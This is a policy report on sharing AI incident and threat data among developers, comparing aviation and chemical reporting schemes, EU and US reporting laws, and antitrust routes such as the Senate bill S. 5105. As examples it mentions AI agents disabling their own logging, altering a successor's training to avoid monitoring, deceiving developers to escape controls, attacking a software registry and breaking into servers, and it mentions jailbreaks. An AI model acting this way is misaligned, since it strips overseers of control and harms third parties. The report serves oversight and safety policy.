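| ASRS (US aviation) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff | NASA | Names of people and companies | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database | No fine or licence suspension for most inadvertent violations |
| ASIAS (US aviation) | Airlines and other operators | MITRE | Which operator supplied the data | Joint studies and comparisons with the average | An agreement that limits disclosure and use |
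| Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | Staff, then their employers | National authorities or the EU's aviation agency | Personal details and, usually, company names | Safety reviews, and extracts on request | A ban on using reports to assign blame, with exceptions |
| Process Safety Incident Database (chemicals) | Participating companies | Center for Chemical Process Safety | Names of companies and sites | Individual accounts of incidents | Anonymity and a contract |
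| REACH (EU chemicals) | Manufacturers and importers | The EU's chemicals agency, through joint registration | Production, sales and market shares | Hazard studies, for a share of the cost | Confidentiality rules and a right to payment |

### NASA's reporting system

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, had a narrow escape after a misunderstanding about when to descend. The pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA flight 514 crashed while approaching the same airport after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board.

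The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. NASA took it over in April 1976 and still runs it with FAA funding as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, NASA's role keeps a buffer between the people who report safety lapses and the officials who police aviation.

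NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert an organisation that could fix the problem, without naming the reporter. They may also phone the reporter with questions. They then cut off the identifying section of the form and return that section to the reporter as proof of submission. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. Its analysts also remove company names, according to NASA (2016).

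In return, the FAA won't fine reporters or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they file within 10 days and have a clean record for the previous five years. It can still find that they broke the rules, and this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA isn't allowed to ask NASA for information that could reveal who was involved, and NASA isn't allowed to provide it.

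From 1976 through 2023, NASA received more than two million reports, 106,087 of them in 2023, and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross so that crews wouldn't mistake the marked area for one in use. AOPA credits the reporting system with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from unrelated conversation at critical stages of a flight.

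These are good examples of hazards that somebody fixed, but they don't show how many accidents the system has prevented. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also warns against treating the number of reports as a valid statistic. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise may only mean that people have become more willing to file.

An AI version could take reports from individual engineers. If an agent switched off its own logging during a test, the engineer who noticed could report it without waiting for the company to decide what to disclose, and rivals would see only the edited lesson. But engineers would need more protection than pilots get. A report on an unreleased model could breach their duty of confidentiality to their employer, and a regulator's promise not to fine them wouldn't excuse that breach.

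### Airlines' data at MITRE

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in October 2007, collects data from companies. ASIAS's *About* attributes participants' trust to a guarantee that sensitive information would be used only to advance safety. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and their employees' safety reports, which MITRE, an American non-profit, combines with government and public data. ASIAS's *Overview* explains that the airlines' data is kept de-identified to encourage broad participation. Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) calls MITRE a "trusted third party", which is close to what the European Commission means by a trustee.

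The American business aviation association, NBAA (2019), reported that 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators, 12 universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance organisations were taking part by April 2019.

Each participant signs a memorandum that limits disclosure of proprietary information. *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* also describes a benchmarking service that lets an airline compare its rate of terrain warnings or collision-avoidance instructions with that of all the other participants.

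AI developers should be cautious about copying this service. An airline that finds it has more terrain warnings than average has a reason to investigate, and it doesn't advertise its warning rate to sell tickets. AI developers do compete on safety, so knowing the average could tempt some of them to do less, as with pooled testing hours. EU aviation law is more careful, with a recital to the regulation on aviation reports saying that member states should not use the exchange of these reports to set benchmarks for safety performance.

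Evidence that ASIAS has made flying safer is weaker than the programme's reputation suggests. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counted 19 safety enhancements from ASIAS data. McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, credits ASIAS with helping to improve American aviation safety dramatically, but MITRE published that article about its own programme. The best-known statistic is an 83% fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. The Flight Safety Foundation credits that fall to an older partnership between government and industry. ASIAS existed for only about the last year of the period, when there was much less risk left to remove.

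### The EU's aviation repository

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other aviation workers to report significant safety events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform its national authority or the EU's aviation agency. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, a final one within three months. A voluntary channel covers lesser hazards. National authorities pass the reports to a central European database within 30 days of recording them.

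An airline has to request information from that database, and an official decides how much it strictly needs. If the information is unrelated to the airline's own equipment, operations or field of activity, the official will normally supply it only in aggregated or anonymised form. To get more, the airline must justify its request in detail and in writing. It may use the information only for the purpose it gave and may not pass it on without consent.

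AI developers could likewise match the detail they share about an incident to its relevance to the recipient. Two developers that run their agents in the same commercial test environment have good reason to see the details of a fault in it, much like two airlines that fly the same aircraft. A developer that uses different software may need only a general warning.

The regulation forbids authorities and companies from using the reports to assign blame. Member states must also generally refrain from prosecuting minor, unintended breaches that they learn about only from a report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence, and national criminal law still applies.

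The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviewed the first few years. The number of reports filed each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. But outside parties made only 86 requests for information up to the end of 2019, of which authorities refused six, while the database grew by about 1.4 million reports. Companies also learn from expert groups and the aviation agency's annual safety reviews, but few seem to have formally requested information.

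The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The European Commission concluded only that the regulation had probably contributed, because it couldn't separate the effect of reporting from everything else that makes flying safer. It also found that 11 member states had failed to designate a body to protect reporters, and that readers could sometimes work out who an anonymous report was about, especially in small organisations. There are so few leading AI developers that readers could sometimes work out which company a report was about, too.

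### Chemical companies' incident database

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The centre began with 17 companies and now has more than 200 corporate members. Its Process Safety Incident Database is voluntary, so it is closer than the aviation schemes to what AI developers might set up themselves. Participating companies submit accounts of their own accidents and near misses, and can search those submitted by others. The centre removes the names of companies and sites.

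Participants can therefore read about individual incidents, which is more useful to an engineer than an average. But an account of a failure may reveal how a company makes its product, so somebody has to remove those details as well as the company's name.

The database gives companies no immunity from regulators or lawsuits, so they rely on anonymity and the terms of participation for protection. Cautious lawyers may remove useful details from reports before companies submit them. There is little evidence that the database has prevented accidents. Because companies choose what to submit, nobody can use the database to calculate accident rates or compare participants fairly with other firms.

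The centre also publishes the *Process Safety Beacon*, a free monthly bulletin for plant workers. Each issue explains one accident and how to avoid it. A small company that can't join the database still gets some of its lessons, which reduces the risk of foreclosure.

### REACH and the limits of compulsory sharing

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, is the best European legal precedent. It covers the hazards of substances rather than incidents, but it requires competitors to share data and limits what they may discuss.

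Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. Companies that register the same substance generally have to do so jointly. If one of them has already tested it on vertebrate animals, the others must use that study instead of repeating it, and pay a share of the cost. By June 2018, after the last deadline for chemicals already on the market, about 13,600 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations for some 21,500 substances. Sharing studies has clearly reduced repeated animal testing, but it is harder to show how many people REACH has protected from harm.

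Article 25 of REACH restricts this sharing to technical data, especially on the substance's properties. It prohibits companies from exchanging information about their market behaviour, including production capacity, sales volumes and market shares. The agency's data-sharing guidance adds that competition law still applies, and that companies should share no more than REACH requires and use an independent trustee if they have to handle sensitive information.

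Even if companies give their confidential figures only to a trustee, the trustee's results can reveal them. Suppose two companies split the €200,000 cost of a study in proportion to how much of the substance they make. A trustee collects both figures and tells the first company to pay €60,000. If that company makes 300 tonnes, it can work out that its rival is paying €140,000 and makes 700 tonnes. The companies could avoid this by splitting the cost equally or by using broad tonnage bands.

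REACH also lets a company appoint a representative to deal with the other registrants, and the agency does not normally reveal the company's identity to them. This helps a manufacturer that doesn't want its rivals to know it is about to enter a market. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement to report a failure of an unreleased model without identifying itself to its rivals.

A toxicity study of a solvent reveals very little about the companies that sell it, because they all sell the same molecule. AI models differ, so a study of how one fails also reveals something about its developer's work. REACH is therefore a better precedent for sharing information about faults that developers have in common, such as a weakness in widely used test software or a jailbreak that works on several models, than for sharing a report on a single model's abilities. REACH also imposes a duty to share,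 which no AI law yet does.

### What AI developers must report

AI laws require developers to tell an authority about certain incidents. The table gives the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | In force? | What other developers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes | Nothing guaranteed |
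| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Normally within 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Nothing guaranteed |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
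| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Annual reports from the new office |

Article 55 matters most for the largest developers because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under Article 101 of the AI Act, which is separate from the competition rule in Article 101 TFEU.

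The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for the developers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Hennis notes that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while under the Code developers should consider them when they reassess their own risks. The Code doesn't require developers to report near misses to anyone.

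Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting regulation postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Article 73 depends on those rules to identify the systems it covers, so it will probably produce few reports before they apply.

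California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". In summary, they are:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

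If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The last category is unusual because it covers incidents in which nobody is hurt. But the law would probably not have required a report on the four test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because nobody was killed or injured and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

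### Which incidents reached the AI Office

OpenAI formally reported the hack of Hugging Face, one of its best-known incidents of 2026, to the AI Office, but not two others, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One of those two involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claims about exploiting flaws.

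In the other case, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, discussing the wiki, as saying that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Hennis took this to be a report on the wiki. Euractiv's article, published 11 days later, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki incident. Euractiv's account is probably right, because it treats each incident separately, and the spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

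The wiki is a hard case under the AI Act. Hennis points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a wiki full of agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly, but the wording allows that reading.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers incidents during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model that isn't yet on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Other developers could often learn most from failures before release, because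 they may be about to run the same test.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices in response. The Commission probably would not have needed to ask for the number if the formal reports had covered every incident.

Some information is shared more widely. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, an overview of technological developments that covered incidents. This may help with policy, but it doesn't replace a bulletin listing what engineers should check. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and if it combines only two or three reports, it may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

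### Reporting to an authority or telling a rival

Reporting to an authority is much safer under EU competition law than sharing directly with rivals, because rivals learn nothing that would help them predict what the developer will do next. The authority can also notice patterns. Three developers might each report a fault in the same test software and think it minor, but an official who reads all three reports can see that it is important.

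The main disadvantage is delay. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that one of its models has broken into another company's servers through an open connection in a test environment. Under the Code of Practice, it might have until 6 March to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the AI Office then took 30 days to write and publish a lesson, rivals would read it on 5 April. A direct warning would have taken an hour, but by 5 April rivals could have run five more weeks of tests with the same open connection.

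An authority can work faster than that. NASA's analysts screen every report within five working days and can send an alert before they finish processing it. That might be fast enough for a badly configured test environment, but it is too slow for a live attack. None of these AI laws requires developers to report every new jailbreak or suspicious address either, so developers would still need to exchange threat data directly.

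Companies may also be less candid with an authority that can punish them. NASA has no power to fine a pilot, but the AI Office receives incident reports and helps to enforce the AI Act. Hennis notes that, under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This offers some reassurance, but far less than the FAA's waiver of penalties or the EU's ban on using aviation reports to assign blame. A developer might reasonably report only what the law clearly requires.

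The aviation systems also depend heavily on minor events. Most of NASA's two million reports describe flights that landed safely, whereas the AI laws mostly set their reporting thresholds at serious harm. Lower thresholds would provide more lessons but require far more staff. Some EU member states told the Commission that collecting and processing aviation reports left them little time for analysis.

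The two routes can work together, but a legal duty covers only what it requires. A developer that must report to the AI Office under Article 55 still chooses whether to copy the report to a rival, so Article 101 of the Treaty applies to that exchange as usual. The official report is also a poor document to share because it must describe possible corrective measures, which may include a delayed release or a new restriction on customers.

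The developer should therefore send rivals only an edited account of the fault. It could also publish that account, so that start-ups and customers receive it at the same time as the largest developers. If attackers can still exploit the fault, the developer may have to share the details privately until there is a fix. No reporting duty would protect that exchange from competition law.

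## Self-assessment, official guidance or a statutory exemption

Developers that want to warn one another directly can seek legal certainty by assessing the exchange themselves, asking a competition authority for its view, or persuading a legislature to exempt it. EU law relies on self-assessment and allows official guidance in limited circumstances. An exemption written for AI exists only as a bill in the US Congress.

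### Self-assessment

The European Commission itself makes the best case for self-assessment in its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022). It argues that firms are generally well placed to judge their own agreements because they are close to the facts and have case law, past decisions and detailed guidelines to work from. The Commission believes this lets them assess their agreements reliably in "the vast majority of cases".

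Self-assessment is also the only method fast enough for a live attack. A security team that finds a jailbreak can't wait for an official to respond, but it can share the details using a form that the company's lawyers approved months earlier. The company doesn't have to describe its weaknesses to an authority, and it can change the form the next day if attackers change their methods. For data as simple as an attacker's network address, the Horizontal Guidelines already provide most of what a company needs to decide whether sharing is lawful.

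The main objection to self-assessment is that a company can be fined when its lawyers are wrong. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a firm that has broken Article 101 can't escape a fine by showing that a lawyer told it its conduct was lawful. Good advice still makes an infringement less likely.

The most cautious participant may set the limits for everyone. If five developers think they can safely exchange monthly counts of blocked accounts but a sixth developer's lawyers disagree, the group must either drop the counts or lose a member. An official answer could settle the disagreement.

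### Guidance letters from the Commission

Since October 2022, firms have been able to ask the Commission for a guidance letter under the new notice. The request must pass two tests. It has to raise a question that existing EU law and guidance don't answer clearly, and a public answer has to add enough legal certainty to be worth giving. On the second test, the European Commission considers one or more of these factors:

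- the economic importance of the goods or services
- whether the firms' aims fit the Commission's priorities or the EU's interests
- the size of the investments involved
- how common the practice is, or could become, in the EU

An exchange of threat data among the leading AI developers could probably satisfy the second test. The first is harder to meet, because the Commission might reply that chapter 6 of the Guidelines already covers information exchange. Developers would do better to ask a narrow question that chapter 6 leaves open, such as whether they may share individual jailbreaks when only a few large firms take part and nobody can aggregate the data.

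The Commission will consider a plan that has reached a sufficiently advanced stage, but it won't answer hypothetical questions. Applicants must identify every company involved, supply full information and give their own view of how Article 101 applies. They can discuss the request with officials in confidence before filing it.

The European Commission will not, in principle, fine applicants for what they did in good faith reliance on a favourable letter, provided that the information they supplied was accurate and the facts haven't materially changed. But the Commission can revoke the letter, and national authorities and courts are free to disagree with it, so a customer could still sue for damages.

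Asking for a letter also carries a risk. If the Commission refuses to issue one, or the applicants withdraw their request, it keeps the information and can use it to open an investigation. That includes any admission in the application, such as a developer's mention of an old exchange of launch dates.

Critics doubt that firms can count on getting an answer. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) objects that meeting the strict criteria only entitles a firm to be considered. The notice also sets no deadline, and the Commission promises only "best efforts" to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do. The previous notice, from 2004, had criteria so strict that the Commission never used it, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Regulator Withdraws Antitrust COVID Temporary Framework*.

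The new notice has done slightly better. The Commission issued the first two letters under it on 9 July 2025, almost three years after adopting it, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025). One letter concerned an agreement to cut carbon dioxide emissions in European ports, and the other concerned a group of carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory* interprets the letters as a sign that the Commission will engage early and relatively quickly when the law is uncertain. Two letters are a short track record, but the carmakers' letter is encouraging for AI developers because it shows that competitors in a concentrated industry can get an answer about a joint project.

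### A decision under Article 10

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because it does not restrict competition or because it meets the conditions of Article 101(3). The regulation reserves this power for exceptional cases where the EU's public interest requires a decision, particularly about new types of agreement.

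Such a decision would give developers much stronger protection than a letter, because national courts and authorities can't contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement. Only the Commission can make one. In *Tele2 Polska* (2011), an abuse of dominance case, the Court of Justice held that a national authority can't declare that a company has not broken the EU rules. It can only decide that it has no grounds to act.

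Developers can't apply for an Article 10 decision, though. The Commission acts on its own initiative, and it doesn't appear ever to have used the power. It would have to publish a summary of what it proposed and give third parties at least a month to comment. That would be a useful check on a pool that shut out start-ups, but it would slow the procedure, and the developers might want to exchange different information by the time the Commission decided.

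### The comfort letter of April 2020

The Commission can move much faster in an emergency. On 6 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the trade association Medicines for Europe asked whether manufacturers could cooperate to prevent drug shortages in intensive care. The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) said two days later that the plan raised no concerns under Article 101.

The manufacturers planned to model demand together, identify one another's stocks and spare capacity, and decide which factory should switch to which medicine. Competition lawyers normally warn against such coordination. AI developers can argue that sharing a jailbreak warning is much less dangerous to competition, and that the Commission should be at least as willing to approve it.

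The letter depended on four safeguards:

1. Any manufacturer could take part.
2. The participants kept minutes of every meeting and gave the Commission copies of their agreements.
3. They exchanged only the confidential information they needed, and the association or an outside firm collected it and returned it in aggregated form.
4. The cooperation would end when the risk of shortages was over.

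The letter did not cover any discussion of prices, and manufacturers also had to agree not to raise prices by more than their costs justified.

Most of this would transfer to AI, but the insistence on aggregated data would rule out sharing live threat indicators. The time limit would also need some thought, since attacks will continue after an emergency ends. A review every year or two might serve the same purpose.

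The precedent has two important weaknesses. First, the Commission had asked the manufacturers to talk to one another, provided the forum and steered the discussions, and it has no such role in the AI developers' exchanges. Second, it presented the letter as an exception. According to Bristows' *European Commission resurrects comfort letters to combat COVID-19*, the Commission had said after 2004 that "there is no place any more" for comfort letters. It withdrew its temporary pandemic rules in October 2022. Developers facing an urgent threat would now apply under the 2022 notice, which can also be used in a crisis.

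The table compares the European options.

| Option | Who starts it | Time needed | Protection from a Commission fine | Binding on national courts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developers | Hours to weeks | None if they are wrong | No |
| Guidance letter | The developers | No deadline | Yes, in principle, if they rely on it in good faith | No |
| Article 10 decision | The Commission | Probably many months | Yes, for the agreement it covers | Yes |
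| Comfort letter, as in 2020 | The industry, after the Commission asked it to cooperate | Two days | Strong practical assurance, on conditions | No |

### What the Commission has said about AI

The Commission does not appear to have published any guidance on how Article 101 applies to cooperation on AI safety. The nearest thing to a statement came from its president, Ursula von der Leyen, who told the European Parliament on 16 September 2026 that the EU would invite the major AI developers to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). She didn't give a date for the discussions or name any companies.

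Developers shouldn't read this as legal permission. Von der Leyen was talking about the speed of development, not about jailbreaks or incident reports, and encouragement from a public authority doesn't give firms immunity. The next day, the EU's top antitrust enforcer described competition in AI as a check on risk, so the Commission may not have a settled view.

The developers may simply not have asked. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive wanted an antitrust waiver from Washington and that nobody had requested anything similar from Brussels. The Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, but an Article 10 decision would have much the same effect, and a guidance letter would remove most of the risk of a fine. Constantin therefore goes too far in saying that Europe has no waiver to grant.

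The planned revision of Regulation 1/2003 could improve these procedures, but under the timetable MLex reported in December 2025, the member states would agree on a text in 2027 at the earliest.

### American guidance

American developers lost their main official guidance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented and now chairs the FTC, said the decision had "left millions of businesses in the dark", as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, agreed that replacing the guidelines was key to certainty.

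The agencies' inquiry into a replacement closed to comments in April 2026. According to Just Security, several commenters asked for guidance on AI security, including the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The Trump administration also promised that month to help companies coordinate against distillation. Assefi was more guarded. He said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

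The agencies don't appear to have published new guidelines since then. The antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November discussed guidance as something the agencies might still provide.

Companies can meanwhile ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Some of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts considered this enough, especially if the agencies answered promptly. Just Security objects that an answer often takes months. It adds that the U.S. procedure for notifying the government of a joint research venture generally suits only formal contracts, not engineers who need to talk within days.

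The objection that review takes too long is strong for a single urgent question but weaker for a standing arrangement. The electricity companies and TruSTAR asked the department to review a method of sharing threat information, not each warning. AI developers could do the same, and would then face the delay of a few months only once.

However quickly it comes, guidance can't stop a private plaintiff from suing, and this is the main argument for legislation.

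### What the Senate bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, US Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), which would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. The bill defines six risks, which are simplified below, each with an example of what a developer might share about it.

| Covered risk | Possible example |
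|---|---|
| A "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or an entity it controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Accounts traced to a state-controlled laboratory |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen |
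| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or operators lose control of it, with a serious effect on security or public health | A fault that could make an agent shut down a power plant |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or switch it off | A model that disabled its own logging in a test |
| AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model that altered its successor's training to avoid monitoring |
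| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or serves a covered nation | A hidden backdoor in a widely used training dataset |

This list covers several things that the 2015 cybersecurity law probably doesn't, including dangerous jailbreaks and test results on an unreleased model. But the list leaves out many ordinary forms of misuse. For example, a jailbreak that helps fraudsters write convincing emails would not normally qualify, and neither would distillation by a European start-up that wants a cheap customer-service model.

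Developers might also struggle to prove that a campaign belongs on the list. Its operators may use false names, and a private Chinese company isn't necessarily controlled by the Chinese state. When the first warning goes out, the sender may know only that 500 accounts are behaving strangely.

The bill protects an exchange of information or assistance only if the companies act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may have other purposes. If developers spend 50 minutes of a call on stolen model weights and ten on their release plans, a court would have to decide whether ten minutes is insubstantial. A recipient must also use what it learns for security and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. A clean team could be one such control.

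The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company raises it after being sued and must then prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it qualifies. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor", but a company could still spend years in court before learning whether the exemption protected it.

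Developers could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could apparently begin the restriction the same day. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller developers might never learn why several new models were late.

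The government could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove that they qualified for the exemption. Even if they had acted in good faith, it could do so by showing that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. A Just Security article by people who helped to shape the bill argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That may be too optimistic about the coordinated delays, because the department would have to assess them quickly, relying mostly on the companies' own account of the danger.

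### Price, cost and what the bill leaves in

The Senate bill's protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 law also rules out exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive planning, two items that the Senate bill omits.

This is understandable because developers can't easily investigate distillation without naming suspicious customers, or warn about an unreleased model without revealing that it exists. But customers and future products are also what rivals most want to know about. Under the bill, the main protection against misuse would be the exclusive-purpose test rather than a clear ban.

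These exclusions apply to exchanges of information and assistance, but not to coordinated delays and limits. The sponsors' summaries don't make this clear. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts, and *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies must give notice before "any coordinated action". The bill's text requires notice only for a delay or another limit on AI. Companies could also argue that the text permits a joint refusal to serve suspected distillers as a limit on the "use" of AI, even though the same refusal would normally be a boycott.

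### The bill's progress and its supporters

The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), recorded only the bill's introduction as of late July. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the effort in the House.

The sponsors also tried a faster method. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the final version will contain it. The defence bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year, but negotiators can drop a provision for reasons unrelated to its merits, as supporters of the 2015 law have reason to fear.

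Google, Health-ISAC, the conservative Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups support the Senate bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of those safety groups, argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is perhaps the best argument for the bill, because it holds even if the companies have exaggerated their fear of antitrust law. If they still didn't share after Congress exempted them, it would be clear that something other than antitrust law was stopping them.

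### Opposition to an exemption

Most of the public opposition is to a coordinated slowdown, which Amodei proposed on 12 September, not to sharing threat data. The two are hard to separate in the Senate bill because it would permit both.

On 15 September, Ferguson gave the first public indication of the Trump administration's attitude. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He seems to worry that large companies will use regulation to burden smaller competitors while an exemption frees them from competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that others in the administration share this worry.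 In that article, the AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a slowdown.

In 2025 Gail Slater, who then ran the Antitrust Division, saw no exemption for AI firms on national security grounds, according to MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*. The Senate bill's published endorsements include one from a "Gale Slater" of the think tank American Compass, probably the same person, who calls the exemption well crafted. The two positions are compatible if she opposes exempting companies for their importance but accepts a narrow exemption for what they do about a specific threat.

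The lawsuit that followed Amodei's essay shows why developers want protection from private plaintiffs. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming subscribers. On this theory, a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for a model that improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

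The plaintiff would have to show an agreement, and public statements alone may not be enough. After Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed and would match one of Anthropic's commitments, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Companies can lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. But if the court allowed the case to proceed, it could order the companies to hand over private messages, and the plaintiff could cite a release date that an engineer had mentioned in a security channel as evidence of an agreement.

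The Senate bill would probably not have helped the defendants even if it had already been law. If they agreed on a slowdown, they would have needed to notify the Justice Department first and identify a specific covered risk, and they don't need an exemption if they made no agreement.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey of antitrust experts also concerned slowdowns. The Chamber said most of the experts preferred guidance to an exemption, but nobody can check this because it published their comments anonymously and did not say how many took each side. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

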